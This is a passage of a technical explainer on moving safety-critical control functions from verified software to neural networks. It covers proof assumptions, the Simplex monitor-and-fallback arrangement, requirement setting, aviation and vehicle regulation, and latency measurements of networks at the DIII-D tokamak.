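# Handing safety-critical control functions from verified software to learned components in stages

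## Control loops, verified software and learned components

Many machines depend on software that reads sensors and commands motors, valves or brakes many times a second. A control function is a task this software performs, such as braking before an obstacle. A system is safety-critical if its failure could injure people or damage property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors as examples. Some control functions run on verified software, meaning that engineers have gone beyond testing and proved that the software meets a written specification, under stated assumptions about its inputs and hardware.

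Engineers also increasingly want a learned component, usually a neural network, to take over part of the work. Its behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The difficult moment is the handover, when authority over the control function passes from one component to another. A component's authority is the set of commands it may send to the actuators (the brakes, motors and valves) without another component's approval.

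### One control cycle

A vehicle is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its control software runs a four-step cycle every 50 milliseconds. It reads the wheel speed and the range sensor to work out the vehicle's state, here its speed and the distance left. It then computes how hard to brake or accelerate, sends that command to the actuators, and waits for the next cycle. The command changes the vehicle's speed, and the sensors measure the new speed in the next cycle, which closes the loop.

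The vehicle travels a metre between one cycle and the next, and the software cannot issue a new command during that metre. Timing is therefore part of safety in a control loop. The response time is the time from the scheduled start of a cycle to the component's output, and an output that arrives too late to be used is a deadline miss. After a miss, the actuators typically hold the old command while the vehicle travels another metre.

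The time available varies widely between machines and between tasks on one machine. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) lists the control cycles at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Plasma pressure control runs on a 50-millisecond cycle, the same as the vehicle's. Prediction of sudden bursts at the plasma's edge runs on a 2-millisecond cycle, and the neural network gets 0.2 milliseconds of it, because processing the measurements, working out the response and driving the actuators take up the rest.

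### What a proof about control software covers

Before the vehicle's software can be verified, someone has to specify what it must do. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) work through almost the same problem in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, using a car that must stop at or before a stop sign. If *d* is the distance left to the sign, the whole specification is that *d* never falls below zero.

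Whether the software can keep to it depends on four quantities: the speed *v*, the braking *b* that the vehicle can guarantee, the strongest acceleration *A* it is capable of, and the longest time ε between two decisions. From speed *v* the vehicle needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. With guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. But the software must look one cycle further ahead, since a decision it makes now stands until the next one. It may do something other than brake only if

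*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*) ≤ *d*

The added term covers one full cycle at maximum acceleration, plus the extra braking distance that the added speed requires. With *A* at 2 m/s² and ε at 0.05 seconds, the left side comes to 41.4 metres. The software must brake when closer than that and is otherwise free to choose.

The proof uses induction over cycles to show that the distance left is always at least the stopping distance. This claim, the invariant, holds at the start by assumption. If it holds when a cycle begins, it holds when the cycle ends, because braking uses up distance no faster than it shortens the stopping distance, and the inequality rules out any acceleration that would break the invariant. A vehicle that can always stop within the distance left has not passed the obstacle. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion,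 checks the proof for all positive values of *A*, *b* and ε at once, which is more cases than any test programme could drive.

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least *b*, that the software runs at least once every ε seconds, and that the speed and distance readings are correct. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking from 20 m/s with 41.4 metres left hits the obstacle at about 8.3 m/s, roughly 30 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because the braking is weaker than *b*.

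A model can also be wrong in a way that makes the proof empty. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control whose model of the physics leaves out speeds above the set limit. The proof that the car never exceeds the limit succeeds even when they swap in a faulty controller that always accelerates.

Similar gaps remain when the proof is about real code instead of a model. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the machine-checked proof of the C code in seL4, an operating system kernel. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The developers reasonably see this as a strength, since a reviewer can examine a short list of assumptions far more easily than many thousands of lines of code. Someone still has to check each assumption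 by means other than proof.

### Why a large network rarely has such a proof

In principle, a neural network can be verified in the same way. It is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and a verifier can check whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. If no such input exists, the network behaves correctly over the whole range. For a small network that receives only speed and distance and returns an acceleration, the vehicle's requirement translates directly into a search for a speed and a distance that fail the inequality but make the network do something other than brake.

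One obstacle is the lack of a specification. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods cannot start without a precise mathematical statement of correctness, and for many networks nobody has one. If the input is a camera image, the requirement would have to pick out every possible picture in which something solid stands 41.4 metres ahead, and there is no formula for that. Verifiers therefore often settle for a local property, for example that small changes to one picture do not change the network's answer, which leaves all the other pictures unverified.

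The other obstacle is size. Neural network verification is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, judge that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model (a large network trained on broad data). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), writing about the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call verification successful for traditionally designed systems but say it "remains an open problem" for neural networks.

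They also note that many verification algorithms model the network in exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. A counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can therefore appear or vanish depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. So even a successful proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that controls the brakes.

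### Why engineers want one anyway

Existing software and engineering set a high safety standard for learned components to meet. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flight sectors, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. The case for learned components is that they can perceive more and control more efficiently than the programs they replace.

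Fusion research has some of the clearest current examples. Chen and colleagues report that one network at DIII-D takes under 8 milliseconds to approximate a reconstruction of the plasma's state that previously had to be done offline. Another replaces a physics program that its developers had already simplified to make it fast enough.

At MAST Upgrade, a tokamak in England, the plasma control system now includes networks that predict the plasma's shape from its electric currents. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) presents them as a way to reduce reliance on calculations that experts must prepare in advance. The companion paper on integration and testing reports that the scheme has since controlled real plasmas in a range of scenarios.

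The reason for using learned components is different in robotics. A robot that follows spoken or written instructions through a cluttered room needs to interpret language and images, and hand-written control rules are not enough for that. The existing systems at the tokamaks are physics codes and conventional controllers, so replacing them gives up less assurance than replacing software that has been proved correct. The reasons for using learned components still apply to verified software.

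### Four jobs in the loop

"Using a neural network for control" can mean at least four different things, and they carry different risks.

A learned component can **estimate the state** from sensor data, such as the distance to an obstacle, while the old software selects the response. The reconstruction network at DIII-D does this. A related task is predicting how the machine will respond to a command. Some controllers test many candidate commands on a model of the machine before sending one, so the model has to run many times within a single cycle. *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network for this purpose on a programmable chip.

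An estimator has no authority, but its errors can cause a collision even when the verified software works as proved. Suppose the network places the obstacle five metres too far away. The verified software then starts to brake when the estimated distance is 41.4 metres and the true distance is 36.4 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6 m/s.

A learned component can **propose a command** that another component may refuse. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's system for engineering and space operations, in which learned models suggest actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. In the vehicle, the network would request an acceleration and a separate check would accept or reject it.

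A learned component can **choose the command**, sending its output to the actuators without further approval, while conventional software still supplies some of the inputs or limits the options. For example, Corsi and colleagues split a robot's software between a large network and a small one. The large network converts images and instructions into a short list of bounded numbers. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines that list with readings such as laser distances and picks the final action. Because the second network is so small, a verifier can map out where its choices are safe for any output from the large network. The guarantee is statistical, so a small fraction of the mapped region may still contain errors, and a runtime check covers the region outside the map. The robots committed no safety violations in tests with this arrangement.

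A learned component can also **replace the whole controller**. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) reports experiments on DIII-D in which an agent trained by trial and error controlled the plasma's shape, with average errors of about 2.6 to 3.4 centimetres. The comparison with the conventional controller was done in a simulator, so the experiments show that the agent can control the shape on the real machine, but give less evidence about whether it does so better than the conventional controller.

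### The basic arrangement and where it came from

If nobody can verify the network, engineers can build the system so that its safety does not depend on the network. This usually takes three more parts: a runtime monitor, a fallback controller and a switch. The monitor is a program that checks the running system against a written property. The fallback is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned component is not allowed to continue. The switch uses the monitor's result to give control to either the learned component or the fallback.

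The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For the vehicle, the fallback is full braking, and at 20 m/s the vehicle must be at least 40 metres from the obstacle to be in the region. The switch has to trigger slightly earlier, at 41.4 metres, because it too can act only once per cycle.

That is the same inequality as before. In one version of their model, Quesel and colleagues let the controller choose any acceleration between full braking and full throttle, as long as the inequality holds, and the proof covers every such choice. A neural network can therefore choose the acceleration under the same condition. Even if its choices are poor or wrong, the vehicle still stops in time, provided that the brakes, timing and measurements are as assumed.

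This arrangement is the Simplex architecture. Recent papers tend to credit it to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the article's design as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. The idea is older. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) were concerned with letting factories and defence systems upgrade their software without shutting down, rather than with neural networks.

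The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, which made upgrades pointless or dangerous. The vote would cancel any improvement made to a minority of the computers, while a bug introduced into the majority would bring down the system. The simplex architecture let the new program differ from the old one and judged it by whether the machine stayed within safe limits. At demonstrations, its developers invited the audience to insert bugs into the software that balanced an upright pendulum, and the pendulum stayed up. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

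The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one built on the much older control laws of the 747. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha argues that the normal controller should fly the aircraft only where the secondary one could keep it stable. He also lists three properties that still need proof: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite those faults.

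These conditions are easy to skip. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, criticize much of the literature for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switch, and warn that the safety guarantees are lost without verification. Neural networks also make it harder to separate the parts, because they usually run on large general-purpose operating systems with erratic timing and many openings for attack. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, addressed this by isolating the network from the monitor and the fallback on the same chip, and tried the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

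The 1995 report also described how to bring in a new component: start it, feed it live data, monitor its output without using it, and only then switch over. Today a handover typically starts in simulation and moves to shadow operation, in which the learned component receives live inputs while another controller acts. The component then gets limited authority in a narrow operating envelope (the speeds, weather and loads for which the system is approved), and wider authority as evidence builds up. Before each step, someone has to determine whether the learned component meets the requirements of the control function, and what a formal check of the monitor or the logs can establish about the handover itself.

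## Setting the requirements the learned component must meet

Requirements for a learned component start with what could go wrong with the machine. In the process the National Academies describe, safety engineers usually identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and choose safeguards. They then write down what the system and its software must do, and design, build and test against those requirements. Machine learning makes it easy to reverse this order, because a team can train a network that scores well on tests before deciding what it must never do.

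### From a hazard to numbers

The vehicle from the earlier example is now driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle. Its acceleration (2 m/s²), guaranteed braking (5 m/s²) and 50-millisecond control cycle are unchanged. From this speed it needs 10 metres to stop. The learned component is a neural network that reads the sensor data and requests an acceleration anywhere from full braking to full throttle.

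The hazard is a collision. If the vehicle starts braking one metre too late, it hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. The engineers work backwards from the collision to find how the network could cause it. The network's output might arrive late, be wrong, make the speed oscillate, or stop altogether. Someone might also use the network in conditions it wasn't trained for.

In practice, engineers define the operating envelope first, because every number in the requirements depends on it. For a vehicle, the envelope might be speeds up to 10 m/s, fixed obstacles, and dry surfaces on which the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If rain cuts the braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10 metres, and a network that learned to brake on dry ground starts braking 2.5 metres too late. The engineers can exclude wet surfaces from the envelope or set a lower speed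 limit for them.

The vehicle also needs a way to detect when it leaves the envelope. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather, which might use satellite positioning to find the road and a camera to check for fog. If that check relies on machine learning, it will introduce errors of its own. Where possible, it is safer to define the envelope by quantities that simple sensors can measure, such as speed or load.

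The limit on response time comes from a budget for one pass through the loop:

| Step | Time allowed | Time since the cycle began | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 ms | 10 ms | 0.10 m |
| Inference (running the network) | 25 ms | 35 ms | 0.35 m |
| Monitor and switch | 5 ms | 40 ms | 0.40 m |
| Actuation | 40 ms | 80 ms | 0.80 m |

The three computing steps take 40 ms and leave 10 ms of slack in the cycle. Actuation, the time the brakes need to build up force, delays the braking but uses none of this slack, because it continues into the next cycle while the computer processes new measurements. An obstacle that comes into view just after a sensor reading may also go undetected for 50 ms, until the next reading. In the worst case the vehicle therefore travels for 130 ms, or 1.3 metres, before the brakes respond, and the distance at which the switch intervenes must include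 those 1.3 metres.

The network's output is due 35 ms after the cycle begins. An output that arrives as late as 45 ms can still pass through the monitor and switch before the next cycle, but anything later misses the deadline. Designers may want to use this slack to run a larger network. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe the same pressure in aircraft, where running a network on a single processor core can soon exceed the time limit. They split the work across several cores and generate code whose worst-case execution time (WCET) engineers can still estimate. The 25 ms limit also applies to the worst case, so a network that averages 15 ms but takes 60 ms once an hour does not meet it.

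A separate requirement for output rate should specify one output per cycle, computed from that cycle's measurements. Otherwise, a processor that works on several inputs at once could deliver 20 outputs a second, one per cycle, with each based on measurements 200 ms old. The vehicle would have moved two metres since those measurements were taken.

For stability, the engineers might require the speed to return to within 0.1 m/s of its target in two seconds after a disturbance of 0.5 m/s, without growing oscillations. The National Academies warn that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can produce controllers that are highly effective but become unstable and cause crashes. Delay can also destabilise a control loop, so the requirement must hold at the longest delay in the budget as well as the typical one.

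The requirements must also specify which network failures are acceptable. A late or missing output is tolerable if the monitor detects it in the same cycle and the switch can respond. An old output must not be mistaken for a new one, so each output should carry the number of the cycle it belongs to. If an undetected old output keeps the actuators at full throttle for one extra cycle, the vehicle uses up half a metre of the remaining distance and needs another 0.2 metres to stop.

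The last requirement is the tolerable failure rate. Suppose the operator accepts one collision in 10 million hours of driving and the vehicle approaches an obstacle ten times an hour, which gives one collision in 100 million approaches. If the monitor and fallback fail to catch one dangerous output in a thousand, the network can be allowed at most one dangerous output per 100,000 approaches. This calculation assumes the failures are independent. If fog causes the network to fail and also obscures the sensor the monitor relies on, the factor of a thousand no longer applies. It is practical to choose the tolerable rate early because the number of test runs needed to demonstrate it depends on the figure chosen.

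### Why matching the old software on average is not enough

Average performance reveals almost nothing about safety, so it is a poor way to test the common proposal that the network should perform at least as well as the software it replaces. Suppose the network starts braking 1 centimetre before the last safe point on 99 approaches and 99 centimetres after it on the hundredth. On average it brakes exactly at the last safe point, but it hits the obstacle at 3.1 m/s once in every hundred approaches.

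According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by doing better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If the rare cases later become more common, the error rate rises. A learned component can also perform well on average by relying on the wrong cue. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

The old software has a set of proved properties, which an average cannot capture. Before the handover, engineers should list each property with its assumptions and decide which component will be responsible for it afterwards. The most important property for the vehicle is that the distance left never falls below the stopping distance. This must still hold after the handover, when the switch and the fallback controller become responsible for it. The actuators must also still receive a command every 50 ms,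 so the switch has to send one whether or not the network has produced an output.

Engineers may decide to give up other properties. If the old software provably never stopped the vehicle more than two metres short of the obstacle, losing that guarantee makes the vehicle somewhat less convenient but no less safe. Engineers should still record the decision, because someone may have relied on the guarantee. A warehouse, for example, might have placed its loading point on the assumption that the vehicle always stops within those two metres.

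The assumptions need the same attention, because a handover can invalidate a proof without changing the verified code. If the network shares a processor with the fallback controller, it may slow the controller down and violate the timing assumption in the controller's proof.

Some of the evidence used to verify the old software is meaningless for a learned component. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. Almost any network would therefore meet a full-coverage requirement carried over from the old software.

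### Why the thresholds have to come first

Suppose the engineers time 10,000 cycles and the slowest inference takes 31 ms, which exceeds the 25 ms limit. Someone points out that the cycle has 10 ms of slack and raises the limit to 32 ms. The network now passes, but the test has lost most of its value because the team fitted the limit to the result.

The new limit may still be sensible. Sensing, inference, and the monitor and switch would together take 47 ms, leaving 3 ms of slack in the cycle. But the team has to justify the limit from the time budget and the hazard. It should work out whether 3 ms is enough, record why it changed the limit, and run a new test that the network could fail.

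Choosing among many results can make a poor network look good. If such a network has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure by luck, and a team checks 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only that measure therefore gives very little evidence that the network is good. Similarly, when developers try many networks on one set of test data and keep the best, part of its score is luck.

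Exploratory tests help a team learn what a network can do, and without them the team will probably set unrealistic limits. But these tests are part of the design work. The evidence for the handover should come from later tests, run on new data against limits already in writing.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on learned components, though much of it is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the principle that new technology must not reduce safety. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests they ask applicants what the limits of the system's operational domain are, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will notice if performance declines after deployment. The paper sets no numerical thresholds,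 and the evidence has to connect to the safety assessment of the particular system.

EASA gives more detailed guidance in a series of concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarise the March 2024 paper. The EASA paper's central idea is learning assurance, meaning evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements. Applicants must define performance measures and test the network on independent data that reflect real operating conditions. They must also put a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs, and show that converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it.

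Design assurance levels for aviation hardware and software run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if the developers trained them in advance on labelled examples. A learned component does not qualify for a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

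The aircraft equivalent of the vehicle's braking function could easily be level A or B. Before designing anything, a team planning such a handover should therefore ask the regulator whether an independent monitor and fallback would justify a lower level for the network.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

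In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. Both additions matter for handovers, because many learned controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, and a network with full authority may have nobody supervising it in real time.

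*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines the seventh draft of a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe. The standard has similar limits, covering only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. Developers must still carry out a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. The performance and data requirements come from the system as a whole.

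After a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments, the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the first edition would not cover a plasma controller trained by trial and error, like the one at DIII-D.

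The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap, the FAA wants to keep existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, begin with low-risk functions, and approve only networks that do not change once in service. The roadmap is a strategy and contains no detailed certification rules.

An early case is a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its suggestions. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and then agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The case is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it is of little help in judging a network that commands brakes.

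The FAA has also objected that the joint standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished network. It expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- **Precision:** how closely the output matches the expected output in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside and outside its operating envelope.
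- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

For the vehicle, a sensitivity requirement might limit how much the requested acceleration can change when the distance reading shifts by 10 centimetres. For a handover decision, the FAA's emphasis seems better, because a carefully documented training process can still produce a network that brakes late.

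ASTM International's F3269 is a standard practice for keeping a complex aircraft function within safe bounds through runtime assurance, an arrangement close to Simplex. It addresses how to contain such a function, so a team that follows it still needs separate evidence that the network performs its function well.

Grosvenor and colleagues see this literature and the aviation guidance converging on independent monitors, hard limits and human oversight. But they caution that the documents are "not one certification regime", so a team cannot assume that satisfying one satisfies the others.

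### Road vehicles and machinery

The main document for AI safety in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard needs. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes the focus of ISO/PAS 8800 as safety over the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment. The SAE report covers methods for checking AI components during development and contains no mandatory requirements.

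The legal requirements are less settled if the vehicle is a forklift in a European warehouse. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that in May 2026 the EU removed machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the separate machinery regulation.

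Their article argues for stronger protection and opens with an imagined accident very close to the running example. A forklift's AI system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake never engages. The system leaves no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Whatever the law eventually requires, the vehicle's requirements should include a log of each cycle's sensor readings, network output and switch decision.

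Guidance on whether a component is good enough also leaves open how much authority it should have. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to make a decision from its permission to do so. It proposes that regulators and operators define which decisions a machine may make alone, which need human confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review afterwards. For the vehicle, the requirements could let the network choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s² while the monitor finds the state safe, but give it no way to delay or cancel the fallback controller's braking commands.

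## Measuring latency and throughput

The vehicle's network has 25 ms to run, and its output is due 35 ms after the scheduled start of the cycle. Timing only the network, even over a few thousand runs, leaves out part of the delay.

Response time is the wake-up delay plus the service time. The wake-up delay is how late the operating system starts the program. The service time runs from then until the output is ready, and includes copying the inputs, running the network and copying the result back. Suppose a busy operating system starts the vehicle's cycle 15 ms late. Sensing takes its usual 10 ms and the network runs in 22 ms, within its limit, but the output arrives 47 ms after the cycle was due to start, too late for the monitor and switch to use it in that cycle.

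Chen and colleagues measured wake-up delay and service time separately on the control computers at DIII-D. When they removed one network's real-time priority, its median wake-up delay rose from 1.7 to 26.9 microseconds, while its service time fell slightly, from 205 to 199 microseconds. Timing only the network would have shown a small improvement and missed the longer wake-up delay.

### What each figure can support

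The median response time is good for comparing two processors or noticing that a software update has slowed things down, but it is no help with a deadline, because half of all cycles are slower.

The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of cycles finish. The vehicle runs 72,000 cycles an hour, so with a 99th percentile of 30 ms, 720 cycles an hour, or one every five seconds, take longer than that and could take 31 ms or 300 ms. Two of the DIII-D networks had similar 99th percentiles, 12 and 16 µs, but their slowest responses were 17 and 120 µs.

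The observed maximum is the slowest cycle in the test, but slower cycles may be possible. Some engineers add a safety margin, such as 20%, and treat the result as the worst case. Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* rejects this as highly unsafe, because the test inputs may not have triggered the program's worst behaviour.

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound for every permitted input, provided the analysis models the hardware correctly. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, describes such bounds as a necessary step in building hard real-time systems. They are difficult to calculate for processors with caches, pipelines and branch prediction, because the time an instruction takes then depends on what ran before it. The WCET covers only the program's own execution, so to bound the response time, engineers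 must add the longest possible wake-up delay and the longest wait for other programs.

A deadline is hard if missing it once can cause an accident. For each hard deadline, the team needs either a latency bound shorter than the deadline or a miss rate it can justify given the hazard. In the vehicle, the monitor, switch and fallback controller have hard deadlines because no other component takes over if they are late. They are small conventional programs, so bounding their latency is realistic.

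The network's own deadline is less strict, because the switch can brake when an output fails to arrive. The earlier requirement allowed one dangerous output per 100,000 approaches. If a late output is dangerous only in the one cycle per approach when braking has to begin, and misses are equally likely in every cycle, the network may miss at most one deadline in 100,000 cycles. The second assumption needs checking, because the software that sorts the network's detections may have more to do as an obstacle gets closer.

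Statistical methods are meant to estimate such small rates from measurements. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the slowest times and extends it beyond them. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) describes this as highly reliable when its prerequisites hold, but impossible for some programs and sensitive in practice to the choice of model. Markov's inequality needs no fitted curve, but its bound is extremely conservative. It states that the chance a run takes at least *t* is at most the mean divided by *t*. With a mean of 15 ms, the basic form guarantees only that at most one run in 100,000 takes 25 minutes or longer.

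*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) sets a radar system's time limit at the measured 99.9th percentile plus 5%. A curve fitted to 10,000 runs put the time exceeded once in a million runs 0.4 to 1.3 ms above that limit, so the 5% margin was slightly too small for that rate. The fitted value is itself an extrapolation, because 10,000 runs are far too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly. The paper therefore presents its limit as an empirical result and not as a proof, which is a good model for wording such results.

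### Timing neural networks at DIII-D

Chen and colleagues timed eleven networks, with between 3,000 and almost 8 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Their main test machine at DIII-D has a 16-core processor and an NVIDIA A100 graphics processing unit (GPU), which does thousands of calculations in parallel. Each network ran on a single processor core or on the GPU. After a warm-up, a timer released jobs for 20 seconds at a fixed rate, usually 1,000 a second (1 kHz). The networks handled one input at a time, as a controller must.

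The processor core was faster than the GPU for seven of the nine networks that could run on both, including every network with up to 185,000 parameters. The smallest network produced its output within 3.6 µs in 99% of cycles on the core and within 28 µs on the GPU. In every cycle, a GPU needs a fixed time to copy data, launch the calculation and wait for it to finish. For a small network, this is longer than any time the GPU saves on the calculation itself. On the core, the time grows with the number of parameters, so the GPU was faster for the two largest of the nine networks.

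Response time also depended on the software that converts a trained network into a program. A network with 1.4 million parameters took 1,857 µs on the core with Keras2c, the converter in wide use at DIII-D, and 203 µs on the same core with the XLA compiler. A measured response time therefore applies only to a particular combination of network, compiler and machine. With real-time priority, no network running alone on the main machine missed a deadline.

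The results were much worse when other programs competed for the core. With four busy programs on the same core, the network that reconstructs the plasma's state missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when run at 1 kHz, and its median response time was 5.3 seconds. It had missed none with only one busy program.

The network's share of the core explains the collapse. The network needs about a third of a millisecond of processor time every millisecond, or a third of the core. If the operating system divides the core equally, the network gets up to half of it with one competing task, which is enough. With four, it gets only a fifth, so unfinished jobs pile up with every cycle. A test with light background load would not have revealed this.

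Moving the network to the GPU barely helped. It still missed 18,937 deadlines because a program on the crowded core had to start each calculation and collect the result. With real-time scheduling, a Linux setting that runs the network's program ahead of ordinary ones, the network missed no deadlines under the same load, and the slowest response on the core was 343 µs. The fix is simple, but a software update could undo the setting, and the researchers lacked permission to use it on DIII-D's other GPU machine.

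### When networks share a GPU

The team then ran many networks together, including extra copies of some, in three 20-second runs. In the table, a stream is a queue of work for the GPU, and the misses exclude the first 20 ms of each run.

| Arrangement on the A100 | 99th percentile of the slowest 1 kHz network | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 12 networks, one stream each | 320 µs | 0 of 603,000 |
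| 14 networks, one stream each | 2,230 µs | 47,583 of 621,000 |
| 14 networks, streams with priorities | 2,121 µs | 39,321 of 621,000 |
| 14 networks, merged by rate | 823 µs | 0 of 621,000 |

The two additional networks were the largest, with 5.1 and 7.8 million parameters. They ran at only 200 and 100 cycles a second, but once they shared the GPU, 8.8% of the 1 kHz jobs missed their deadlines. The GPU does not interrupt a running calculation, so the short jobs had to wait for the long ones. Priorities made little difference because they affect only which waiting calculation starts next.

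Merging all the networks that run at the same rate into a single program, or engine, eliminated missed deadlines in the test. The merged 1 kHz engine took 823 µs of each 1,000 µs cycle, which would still be about four times too slow for predicting bursts at the plasma's edge, where the budget is 200 µs.

Another arrangement ran the small 1 kHz networks on the processor core and the rest on the GPU. The 5.1-million-parameter network missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines in this arrangement, but none when all the networks shared the GPU. Without the small networks, the GPU was sometimes idle and lowered its clock speed. In 104 of the 112 misses, the clock had fallen to 765 MHz, from 1,410 MHz when the GPU was busy.

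A processor core can take longer to run a network when it runs the network less often. One network took 89 µs per run at 1,000 runs a second, but 228 µs at its intended rate of 400 runs a second. Testing a component at a higher rate than it will run in service can therefore make it look faster than it is.

The study has several limits. The inputs were random numbers, not plasma measurements. This probably has little effect on calculation time, because most networks do the same arithmetic whatever the numbers are, but it leaves out any delay in the live data. Each run lasted only 20 seconds, and the researchers did not tune two of the compilers. All the networks also started at the same instant, which a real deployment might avoid.

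When twelve networks started simultaneously on one core, they missed 27 deadlines in the first 20 ms of their runs and none afterwards. A learned component that starts up only when it receives authority would therefore be most likely to miss deadlines just as it began to control the machine. A component already running in shadow operation would have finished starting up by then.

### Calculating a bound instead of measuring one

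Unlike these measurements, static analysis can give a worst-case execution time (WCET), because it works from the compiled program without running it. The analysis tool determines the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, uses a model of the processor to bound the time each block of instructions can take, and finds the slowest path through the program. Many neural networks suit this method better than ordinary software does, because their layer sizes fix the number of repetitions in advance.

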